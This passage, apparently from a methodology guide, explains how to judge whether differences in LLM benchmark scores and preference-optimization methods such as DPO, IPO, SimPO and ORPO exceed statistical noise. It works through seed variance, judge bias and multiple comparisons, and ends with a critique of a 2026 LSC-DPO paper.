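Random sampling alone can't explain some of the reported variation between runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 64.4% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and its best run was 13.4 points above its worst. If the replies to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed $\sqrt{0.644\times0.356/1319}$, or 1.3 points. Something that affected many questions at once must also have differed between the runs, perhaps a shared seed or a problem with the set-up. An evaluator can make the same check with a few runs,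 and a standard deviation well above the limit is a reason to look for a fault.

Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise, but it can change which model wins. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.7% with greedy decoding, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 23.5%. With sampling, Qwen2 averaged 16.1% and Llama-3 averaged 18.4%. The evaluator should test the models with the decoding that users will get.

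Song and colleagues also tested the preference-trained Llama 3 models that Meng and colleagues released. On several benchmarks, including GSM8K and AlpacaEval, the trained models' scores varied less between runs than the starting model's. A single run therefore gives a more precise score for a trained model than for the starting model, and an estimate of the noise shouldn't assume that both vary equally.

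### MT-Bench

An MT-Bench score is based on 160 ratings, but these come from only 80 questions, and the second turn of each question builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. A model that writes a dull post will probably also write a dull rewrite, so the second rating partly repeats the information in the first.

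The simplest correct approach is to average each model's two ratings for a question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and treat the results as 80 independent differences. Treating all 160 ratings as independent makes the standard error too small. The correction for clustered questions that Kotawala uses shows by how much. For clusters of $m$ items whose differences have correlation $r$, the true variance of the average is larger by the factor

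$$1+(m-1)r.$$

With two turns per question, the design effect is $1+r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the ratings of the two turns. If $r$ is 0.5, the 160 ratings contain as much information as about 107 independent ones, and if $r$ is 1, they contain as much as 80.

Suppose the 80 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 10-point scale. The 95% interval for the gap between two models is then

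$$\pm1.96\times\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{80}} \approx \pm0.33.$$

Detecting a true gap of 0.1 with 80% power would take $(2.8\times1.5/0.1)^2$, or about 1,760 questions, which is 22 times as many as the 80 in MT-Bench. The smallest gap that MT-Bench can detect with the same power is about 0.47.

The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, and an evaluator should replace it with the value from their own saved ratings. The interval would be ±0.22 with a standard deviation of 1.0 and ±0.44 with 2.0. A gap of 0.1 is too small to detect in any of these cases.

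Published differences are often this small. Zheng and colleagues list three versions of Vicuna-7B with MT-Bench scores of 5.95, 6.00 and 6.04, which are too close to justify ranking them. In the experiment by He and colleagues in section 2, APO lowered the overall average from 7.64 to 7.53, a change that is also well within the noise. The implied one-point fall on math, coding and reasoning is harder to dismiss. With thirty questions, the interval is about ±0.5 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but ratings on math problems may vary more because a wrong answer can lose most of the points.

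### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

An AlpacaEval win rate averages 805 probabilities from the judge, so its noise depends on how those probabilities spread out. Even without seeing them, a reader can work out an upper bound. Let $w$ be the judge's probability on one prompt and $\mu$ its average. Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, $w^2$ is never larger than $w$, and therefore

$$\text{Var}(w) = \mathbb{E}[w^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

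Near a win rate of 50%, the variance of the judge's preference probabilities across prompts is at most 0.25. With 805 prompts, the standard error is then at most $0.5/\sqrt{805}$, or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is at most about ±3.5 points. The interval is this wide only if the judge gives a probability of 0 or 1 on every prompt. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interval would be ±2.0 points.

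By the same argument, the bound for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts is about ±4.4 points if the evaluator first combines the verdicts from both orders into one score per prompt.

These intervals describe one model's raw win rate against the baseline. To compare two trained models, the evaluator should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences, as on GSM8K. For length-controlled win rates, the evaluator should use a bootstrap and refit the regression on each resample of the prompts, because the coefficients are uncertain too.

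### A precise score can still favor the wrong model

More prompts reduce the noise in a judge's average preference, but they can't correct a judge whose preferences differ from people's. If a judge scores longer replies three points too high, that error remains however many prompts the benchmark has.

Judges are also least reliable when the models are close. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts in section 4 is an average over pairs of six very different models. When Zheng and colleagues examined each pair separately, agreement fell from nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs to about 70% for the closest. People probably also disagree with one another more on close pairs, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole drop.

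Suppose people prefer model A's reply on 52% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time whichever reply they prefer. The judge then picks A on

$$0.52\times0.70+0.48\times0.30 = 50.8\%$$

of prompts. The order is right, but A's lead over an even split has fallen from 2 points to 0.8, so detecting it takes about six times as many prompts.

If the judge's errors aren't symmetric, it can rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer A on 52% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 65% of those prompts but on 75% of the prompts where they prefer B, perhaps because it favors B's longer replies. The overall agreement is still 70%, but the judge picks A on only $0.52\times0.65+0.48\times0.25$, or 45.8%, of prompts. A larger benchmark would make this wrong result look more certain.

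The rank correlation of 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena doesn't settle the matter either. Imagine a benchmark that sorts their 38 models into 19 neighboring pairs correctly but gets the order within every pair wrong. Each model is off by one place, so the squared rank errors add up to 38, and the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times38}{38\times(38^2-1)} \approx 0.996.$$

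This benchmark would have a higher correlation than AlpacaEval even though it got all 19 close comparisons wrong. To validate a judge for one-point gaps, an evaluator would have to collect human votes on pairs of models that are that close.

### Rankings that change when a few votes are removed

Small gaps can also be unreliable when models are ranked by human votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard. Such leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the regression in section 5 without the style terms.

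Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affects the difference between two models' strengths, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings. They confirmed every change they report with the new fit, though their search can miss a smaller set of votes that would produce the same change.

| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes (%) |
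|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003 |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015 |
| MT-Bench, judged by a language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74 |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes were enough to swap the ranks of two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In both votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence grows with the difference between its result and the predicted probability. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so the loss affects the ratings about 19 times as much.

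The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for and removed the votes that most affected the ranking. Losing two votes at random would usually have a much smaller effect. Two models whose order depends on two votes out of 57,477 are practically tied, and a leaderboard could show them as tied without losing anything.

The percentages are also hard to compare between datasets. If one model beats another by 5,100 votes to 4,900, the result is two standard deviations from an even split, and removing 201 of the winner's votes, or 2% of the total, reverses it. A lead of 501,000 to 499,000 is just as significant, but removing only 0.2% of the votes reverses it. A larger dataset can therefore look more fragile by this measure even when its evidence is equally strong.

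Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert voters and carefully written questions. Its smaller number of votes and its choice of models may explain the robustness equally well. It covers only six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and the top-ranked model is harder to displace when the leading models are far apart. The NBA figures also suggest that poor voting isn't needed to explain the fragility, since game results don't depend on votes.

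An evaluator can use the same idea on a small judged comparison without special software. If a trained model beats its starting model on 260 prompts and loses on 240, removing 21 wins would reverse the result. Reading the 21 least convincing wins takes about an hour, and if the judge overlooked a wrong answer in several of them, the lead is not worth reporting.

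## Deciding whether one training method is better than another

If a model trained with method A outscores a model trained with method B, and the lead passes the checks in section 6, A's model is probably better on that kind of question. Papers on preference optimization usually make the broader claim that method A itself is better, and so will also help people who train other models on other data. But the two models may also differ in random seed, training data, starting point or tuning effort. The researchers may have tried several methods and reported whichever did best.

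### Training the same model twice

A seed fixes the random choices in training, mainly the order in which the model sees the data. The choice of seed is arbitrary, but it can change a score by several points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed. The variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that the benchmark's 1,000 items implies. The paper's earlier comparisons between recipes had not accounted for this variation.

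Other projects have found much less variation. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), three runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.48 points on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and 0.41 for Qwen3-14B. Evaluators therefore have to measure the variation in their own runs rather than rely on another project's figure.

Suppose a team trains each method with $S$ seeds, and let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the scores across seeds. If $\text{SE}_q$ is the standard error due to the choice of questions (section 6), the gap between the two average scores has a standard error of

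$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{S} + \text{SE}_q^2}.$$

With $\sigma_A=\sigma_B=2$ points and $\text{SE}_q=0.9$, one run of each method gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so even a five-point lead could be due to chance. Five runs of each reduce the standard error to 1.6 points.

Five runs is a sensible minimum, because a standard deviation calculated from very few runs is unreliable. The true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured one after three runs, and about three times after five.

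*SD-Search* (2026), a paper on models that look things up while answering, compares its new method with AutoRefine over five seeds. The new method averaged 42.8% and AutoRefine 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the new method led on every seed. The paper calls this gap consistent but does not claim statistical significance. It could have done so, since a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives a p-value well below 0.01 on those figures. A third method, Thinker-Instruct, averaged 42.9%, so the results do not show that the new method is the best of the three.

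Many papers train each model only once. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a single seed for its main comparisons and correctly states that its confidence intervals apply only to the models it trained.

Changing the seed may also have no effect because of an unnoticed bug. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model with DPO under three seeds and got exactly 51.18% on GSM8K each time. The training program had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so the three runs were identical. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. Identical scores or final losses across seeds are a reason to suspect this kind of bug.

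### Unequal tuning and unequal starting points

Even with many seeds, a comparison is unfair if only one method uses a good learning rate. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings. DPO's results depended strongly on the learning rate and $\beta$, and the paper concludes that developers must tune both for each model, dataset and evaluation. The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide for this tuning, because the settings that minimize it correlate only weakly with the best settings for the benchmarks.

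Tuning can reverse the ranking of two training methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added an adjustable parameter, $\beta$, to ORPO. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, which leaves ORPO's preference loss unchanged, their Llama 3.1 8B model had a length-controlled win rate of about 24.8% on AlpacaEval. Tuning $\beta$ raised this to 28.25%. DPO's best result was 26.82%, which is higher than ORPO's result with $\beta$ fixed at 1 but lower than its result with $\beta$ tuned.

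The starting point can matter even more. ORPO is designed to train a base model directly, combining imitation and preference learning in a single step. In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues used ORPO this way and it reached 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO after a separate SFT stage. When they gave ORPO the same SFT stage and dropped its imitation term, it reached 24.1%. DPO's apparent advantage of almost nine points had come from the SFT stage.

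Unequal tuning also gives the more heavily tuned method a lead by chance. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of four runs will score about 1.0 point above the true average, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points. A developer who tries 24 settings for a new method and four for the baseline therefore gives the new method a head start of nearly a point.

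Developers can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose DPO's settings by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores, and reported averages over three training seeds.

### Trying many methods

Suppose a team compares 19 methods with DPO, and none of them is really better or worse. At the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one of the 19 will look significant is

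$$1-0.95^{19} \approx 0.62,$$

if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 19 comparisons, a p-value has to fall below $0.05/19$, or about 0.0026.

The correction depends on what the team set out to test. If it had named one method in advance as its only candidate, the right significance threshold for that method would be 0.05. If it picked the same method out of 19 after seeing the scores, the threshold is 0.0026.

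### A procedure for comparing methods

1. Before training, name the methods, the benchmarks and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Start every method from the same checkpoint, with the same preference pairs and the same number of training steps. If a method is meant to work without SFT, test it both ways.
3. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, including the baseline, over ranges of settings that suit it. Choose the settings on held-out prompts.
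4. Retrain with the chosen settings under at least five new seeds, and check that the runs differ.
5. Repeat the comparison at a second model size, and preferably in a second model family.
6. Compare the averages across seeds, correct for the number of comparisons, and report the interval as well as the p-value.

Small models make most of this affordable. Li reports that 100 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 30 hours on one H100 processor, or \$90 at Li's price of \$3 an hour.

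### Li's comparison of 20 loss functions

Li followed much of this procedure in about 240 training runs on the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the preference methods used the same program, optimizer and learning rate. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems.

The largest experiment compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5B model, using five seeds for each. The table shows some of the GSM8K results.

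| Method | Average (%) | Standard deviation (pp) | Difference from DPO (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

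Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO after the Bonferroni correction, and it performs worse. ORPO's gain would have been significant as a single planned comparison but misses the corrected threshold by a wide margin. Li concludes that new loss functions bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The advice is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to show that the gains are negligible. Li says five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference with 80% power, but that can't be right, because DPO's scores vary by more than two points. Given the standard deviations in the table, ORPO would have needed a gain of about six points to pass the corrected test.

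Four of the 19 p-values are below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, so some of the alternatives probably differ from DPO at these settings. However, all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, many alternatives would look better at once.

Li's later runs, with the seed bug fixed, are further evidence that IPO is better here. (IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed value.) With three seeds each, IPO scored between 52.01% and 52.54%, and DPO between 48.22% and 49.58%. A Welch test on these six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the difference of 3.2 points is close to the 2.6 points in the larger experiment.

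The seed bug also casts doubt on the larger experiment. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which suggests that those runs were copies. Yet every method's scores varied, even though Li used greedy decoding, which should give identical models nearly identical scores. Li doesn't explain the variation, which makes the p-values in the table less trustworthy.

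### SimPO's rise from worst to best

Li also compared a smaller group of methods across the four model sizes. SGRPO, in the last row, is an online reinforcement-learning method. The first four columns of GSM8K scores use strict matching.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
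| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among these methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and attributes it to model size. A developer who chose a method based on results from the 1.5B model would have rejected the one that scored highest on the 7B model.

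SimPO's first place is doubtful, however. Under flexible matching it comes fourth of the five trained models, probably because it kept writing after a correct answer, which can make the flexible rule mark that answer wrong (section 3). If so, SimPO solved at least 85.8% of the problems and DPO at least 85.0%. This 0.8-point difference is smaller than the standard error of about one point for a single pair of models. Seed variance at 7B is also unknown, because Li made those runs before fixing the bug.

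SimPO was ten points behind DPO at 1.5B and about level with it at 7B. Model size may not be why the gap closed, because Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B to rule out LoRA as the cause, and found almost no difference. But strict scores at that size mostly reflect formatting (section 3), so they are a poor test of LoRA's effect. Two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, also match the original full-training scores to two decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence for two different kinds of training.

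SimPO's poor start may also be a matter of settings. Li gave each method default settings instead of tuning it, with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected replies. The loss reaches its target margin when

$$\beta\,(a_w-a_l)=\gamma,$$

so the preferred reply's average has to exceed the rejected reply's by $\gamma/\beta=5$. In other words, its typical token has to be $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly used a ratio of 0.5, as SimPO's developers recommend, which asks for a factor of only 1.6. For math training on Qwen 2.5 7B, their best $\beta$ for SimPO was 20. Li's result is evidence against SimPO at one unusual setting, and says little about how it would do after tuning.

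### Why the gaps vanished on other benchmarks

At 1.5B parameters, GSM8K scores range over 19.3 points, from SimPO (lowest) to SGRPO (highest). On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the same methods' scores differ by at most 0.54 points. Li notes that the ranking also changes, with SimPO rising from fifth to second. But a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH ranking is probably noise.

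The trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5% on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande, compared with 59.3% for the starting model. Training on grade-school word problems left these scores almost unchanged, whichever loss Li used. This is some evidence that the training didn't damage other abilities, but it doesn't test whether the methods would differ if the training data covered the subjects in these benchmarks.

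The comparison between SFT and the preference methods also calls for caution, because their training data differed. SFT trained the model on GSM8K's reference solutions, which end in exactly the format that strict matching requires, while the preference methods trained it on its own attempts. SFT's five-point lead over DPO at 1.5B could come from the better solutions as easily as from the training method.

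The study also has only one author and tests only one model family. It uses no judged benchmark, so it doesn't show whether ORPO or SimPO produces replies that people prefer. Li has released the code, so others can check the results. Until they do, the study supports trying plain DPO first on math data and distrusting rankings from small models.

### Eight methods with careful tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues covered the judged benchmarks that Li left out, and they tuned every method. They compared eight preference losses after the same SFT stage. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback pairs, and they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on about 53,000 pairs of math solutions.

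For most methods, the project tried at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates. It used 651 GPU-days in total, more than sixty times the computing time of Li's study. The best $\beta$ for Llama 8B ranged from 0.0003 for two methods to 1.0 for SimPO, so a single shared value would have put some methods at a serious disadvantage.

Preference losses can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down separately. Suppose the preferred reply's score is $r_w=2$ and the rejected reply's is $r_l=1$. The pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ is 0.31, and the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ is 1.44. If both scores rise by 3, the gap between them is unchanged, so the pairwise loss stays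 at 0.31, but the pointwise loss rises to 4.02.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | MT-Bench, Llama 8B | Six math tests, Qwen 14B | GSM8K, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 5.31 | 32.8 | 87.3 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 5.22 | 32.3 | 86.6 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 5.31 | 31.5 | 85.9 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 5.52 | 32.8 | 86.9 |
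| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 5.16 | 30.8 | 87.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 5.09 | 30.8 | 86.9 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 5.14 | 31.0 | 87.6 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 4.96 | 30.8 | 83.9 |

(The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates at each method's best settings. The judge for MT-Bench was Kimi K2.5.)

On Llama 8B, the four pairwise methods score within 1.5 points of one another on AlpacaEval. With standard errors of about 0.8, they are hard to tell apart. But every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on both Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. The average gap is 5.1 points on Llama 8B but only half a point on Llama 3B.

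On a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts, the 3B model's win rate was between 90% and 93% with every method except ASFT, which reached 87%. A developer who tested only on summaries would have seen little difference between the methods.

The math results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. With Qwen 14B, a pointwise method has the highest GSM8K score, and the ranges for pairwise and pointwise methods overlap. On MATH500, the pairwise methods score 54.2% to 55.0% and the pointwise methods 50.3% to 51.2%. Li found the reverse pattern, with methods differing on GSM8K but not on harder problems. Li's training problems came from GSM8K, whereas the models here trained on a broader collection of math and already did well on GSM8K.

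### How far to trust the pairwise advantage

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the difference between the two types of method could be due to chance. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and on Llama 8B the actual split gives the largest difference of all 70 on each of four measures. This gives a p-value of $1/70$, or 0.014, for each measure, the smallest this test can produce. The four measures describe the same eight trained models, so they are not four independent confirmations.

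The better evidence comes from experiments that kept the score the same and changed only the type of loss. With the score from AlphaPO, Qwen 14B averaged 31.6% on the six math tests using the pairwise loss and 29.2% using the pointwise loss. With the score from f-DPO, the averages were 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7B, both gaps were about 0.3 points or less.

They suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on moving the general level of the scores for each prompt, as in the example with 2 and 1. A very small model can't use the extra capacity, and a large model has capacity to spare on an easy task, so pointwise losses should be at a disadvantage only between these extremes. Tiny neural networks they trained on artificial data behaved this way. It is less certain whether the same mechanism explains the results for full-sized language models.

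The study chose the best settings by AlpacaEval scores and then reported those same scores, which somewhat inflates every method's result. It also tuned the methods unequally. On Mistral, it tried six values of $\beta$ for DPO, but eight for SimPO, along with seven values of SimPO's margin. On Llama 8B, it tried only one learning rate for SimPO.

The paper also describes no repeated training runs. The four seeds behind the math scores appear to affect only how answers are sampled. As a partial substitute for repeated runs, the paper averages each method's three best settings. On Llama 8B, every pairwise method averaged at least 25.7%, and every pointwise method averaged at most 22.8%. A single lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two types, but small differences between methods of the same type remain unresolved.

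In practice, developers will find a tuned DPO hard to beat by much, and a claim that a new pointwise loss is better needs especially good evidence. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result from small preliminary tests on two review-writing tasks, where IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

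An older comparison, *Insights into Alignment*, covers more benchmarks with much less tuning. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B models with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO and tested them on 13 benchmarks. They used three starting points: an SFT model, the base model without SFT, and Mistral's own Instruct model. The table shows three of the benchmarks, with the best score in each row in bold.

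| Starting point | Benchmark | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | GSM8K | 30.6 | 31.3 | **34.7** | 27.9 |
| SFT model | ARC-Challenge | **61.6** | 59.6 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| SFT model | MT-Bench | **6.75** | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Base model | GSM8K | 36.0 | 19.9 | **42.2** | 34.2 |
| Base model | ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | **68.0** | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Base model | MT-Bench | 4.92 | 3.11 | **6.10** | 6.06 |
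| Instruct model | GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | **38.5** |
| Instruct model | ARC-Challenge | **63.5** | 63.1 | 62.7 | 52.4 |
| Instruct model | MT-Bench | 7.51 | **7.60** | 7.51 | 7.08 |

Each of the four methods ranked first on at least one benchmark for at least one starting model. In training that started from the base model, IPO had the best ARC-Challenge score and by far the worst GSM8K score. With the Instruct model, CPO ranked first on GSM8K and last on MT-Bench, so a paper that used only GSM8K and one that used only MT-Bench could have reached opposite conclusions about CPO.

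Some of these first places rest on leads too small to distinguish from noise. With the Instruct model, CPO, KTO and IPO score within half a point of one another on GSM8K, where a single score has a standard error of 1.3 points. IPO's lead of 0.09 on MT-Bench is also well within the noise. But IPO's 22-point deficit to KTO on GSM8K and CPO's 11-point deficit to DPO on ARC-Challenge are far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

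Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods in all three settings. Their scores don't support this, since KTO never comes first on ARC-Challenge and leads on MT-Bench only when training starts from the base model.

They also ran every method once, with the same learning rate and $\beta=0.1$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B after SFT, the best $\beta$ was 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. The large gaps in the table are real differences between trained models, but some might disappear if each method had its own settings.

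## Applying the checks to a 2026 comparison of preference methods

Readers can apply most of the checks above using only a published paper. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives them more information to do so than most papers. It compares eleven preference methods on two starting models, using two judged benchmarks and six exact-answer ones, and reports several results that complicate its own case.

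### The method and the claim

DPO's updates weaken as the model learns to rank a pair correctly (section 1). The weight on each pair is $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the margin $\log R(y_w)-\log R(y_l)$. LSC-DPO changes $\beta$ during training to hold $z$ near a target $z^*$:

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\big[-\eta(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big]$$

Here $m_k$ is the average margin in training batch $k$, and $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, $m_k=60$, $\eta=0.1$ and $z^*=0.4$. Then $z$ is 0.6, which is too high, so the rule multiplies $\beta$ by $e^{-0.02}$, which lowers it by about 2%.

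Qu and colleagues claim that LSC-DPO consistently beats DPO and its strongest rivals on judged benchmarks. They treat GSM8K and the other exact-answer tests as a check that the model has lost nothing. That is the right role for them after training on UltraFeedback's labels (section 2). The table shows the figures that matter most, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval. (ε-DPO is an earlier method that also adjusts $\beta$.)

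| Method | AlpacaEval, Llama3-8B | MT-Bench, Llama3-8B | GSM8K, Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.8 | 6.3 | 49.20 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 82.18 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 6.6 | 54.97 | 17.2 | 7.6 | 84.46 |
| ε-DPO | 19.6 | 6.9 | 53.15 | 19.4 | 7.6 | 84.53 |
| SimPO | 19.7 | 6.9 | 52.54 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 84.84 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 6.9 | 53.98 | 22.1 | 7.8 | 84.53 |

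### Which gaps exceed the noise

Qu and colleagues give a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points for their AlpacaEval scores. This is plausible, since a raw win rate of 21.1% on 805 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.4 points. They don't publish results for each prompt, so the AlpacaEval margins below are calculated as if the two models had answered different prompts, which probably makes them too wide. The other margins use the rules of thumb from section 6.

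| LSC-DPO compared with | Gap, Llama3-8B | Gap, Qwen3-8B | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval | +3.5 | +4.9 | ±3.0 |
| Best rival, AlpacaEval | +3.0 (SimPO) | +2.7 (ε-DPO) | ±3.0 |
| DPO, MT-Bench | +0.3 | +0.2 | ±0.33 |
| SFT, GSM8K | +4.8 | +2.4 | ±2.7 and ±2.0 |
| DPO, GSM8K | −1.0 | +0.1 | ±2.7 and ±2.0 |

LSC-DPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval exceeds the margin on both models. Its lead over the best rival is borderline on both, and a paired comparison of the saved verdicts could resolve this without collecting new ones.

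MT-Bench adds almost nothing to the comparison. On Llama, LSC-DPO ties with ε-DPO and SimPO, and its leads over DPO are too small to be reliable with only 80 questions. Meng and colleagues had already noted that MT-Bench separates preference methods poorly.

Both GSM8K scores are higher than the SFT model's by more than the margin, which strongly supports the claim that math performance did not drop for these models. However, LSC-DPO has no advantage over plain DPO on GSM8K. On Qwen, the two differ by one question out of 1,319.

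### One training run, and a choice of targets

These margins cover the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs, and Qu and colleagues mention no repeated runs. If each method's AlpacaEval score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of only one point, the margin for comparing single runs would grow to about ±4.1. The lead over DPO would then fall within the margin on Llama but not on Qwen.

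The choice of $z^*$ is a more specific worry. The main results use a target of 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, and the paper lists the AlpacaEval score for every target tested.

| Target $z^*$ | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.30 | 14.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.35 | 20.9 | **22.1** |
| 0.40 | **22.7** | 18.9 |
| 0.45 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.50 | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| 0.60 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
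| 0.70 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Plain DPO | 19.2 | 17.2 |

Each headline score is the best in its column. Qu and colleagues say they first narrowed the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 on a separate development subset of Anthropic-HH (a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies). That is good practice, but it leaves three values to choose from, and Qu and colleagues don't explain why they used different values for the two models.

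A reader can allow for this by averaging over the three. LSC-DPO then scores 21.6% on Llama and 19.9% on Qwen, and its lead over DPO falls to 2.4 and 2.7 points. With a target of 0.40 for both models, LSC-DPO would score 18.9% on Qwen, below ε-DPO's 19.4%.

Six of the eight targets beat DPO on Llama and seven of the eight on Qwen, so a lucky setting is unlikely to explain the method's whole lead. But every comparison in a column depends on the same DPO run.

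### Did the rivals get the same tuning?

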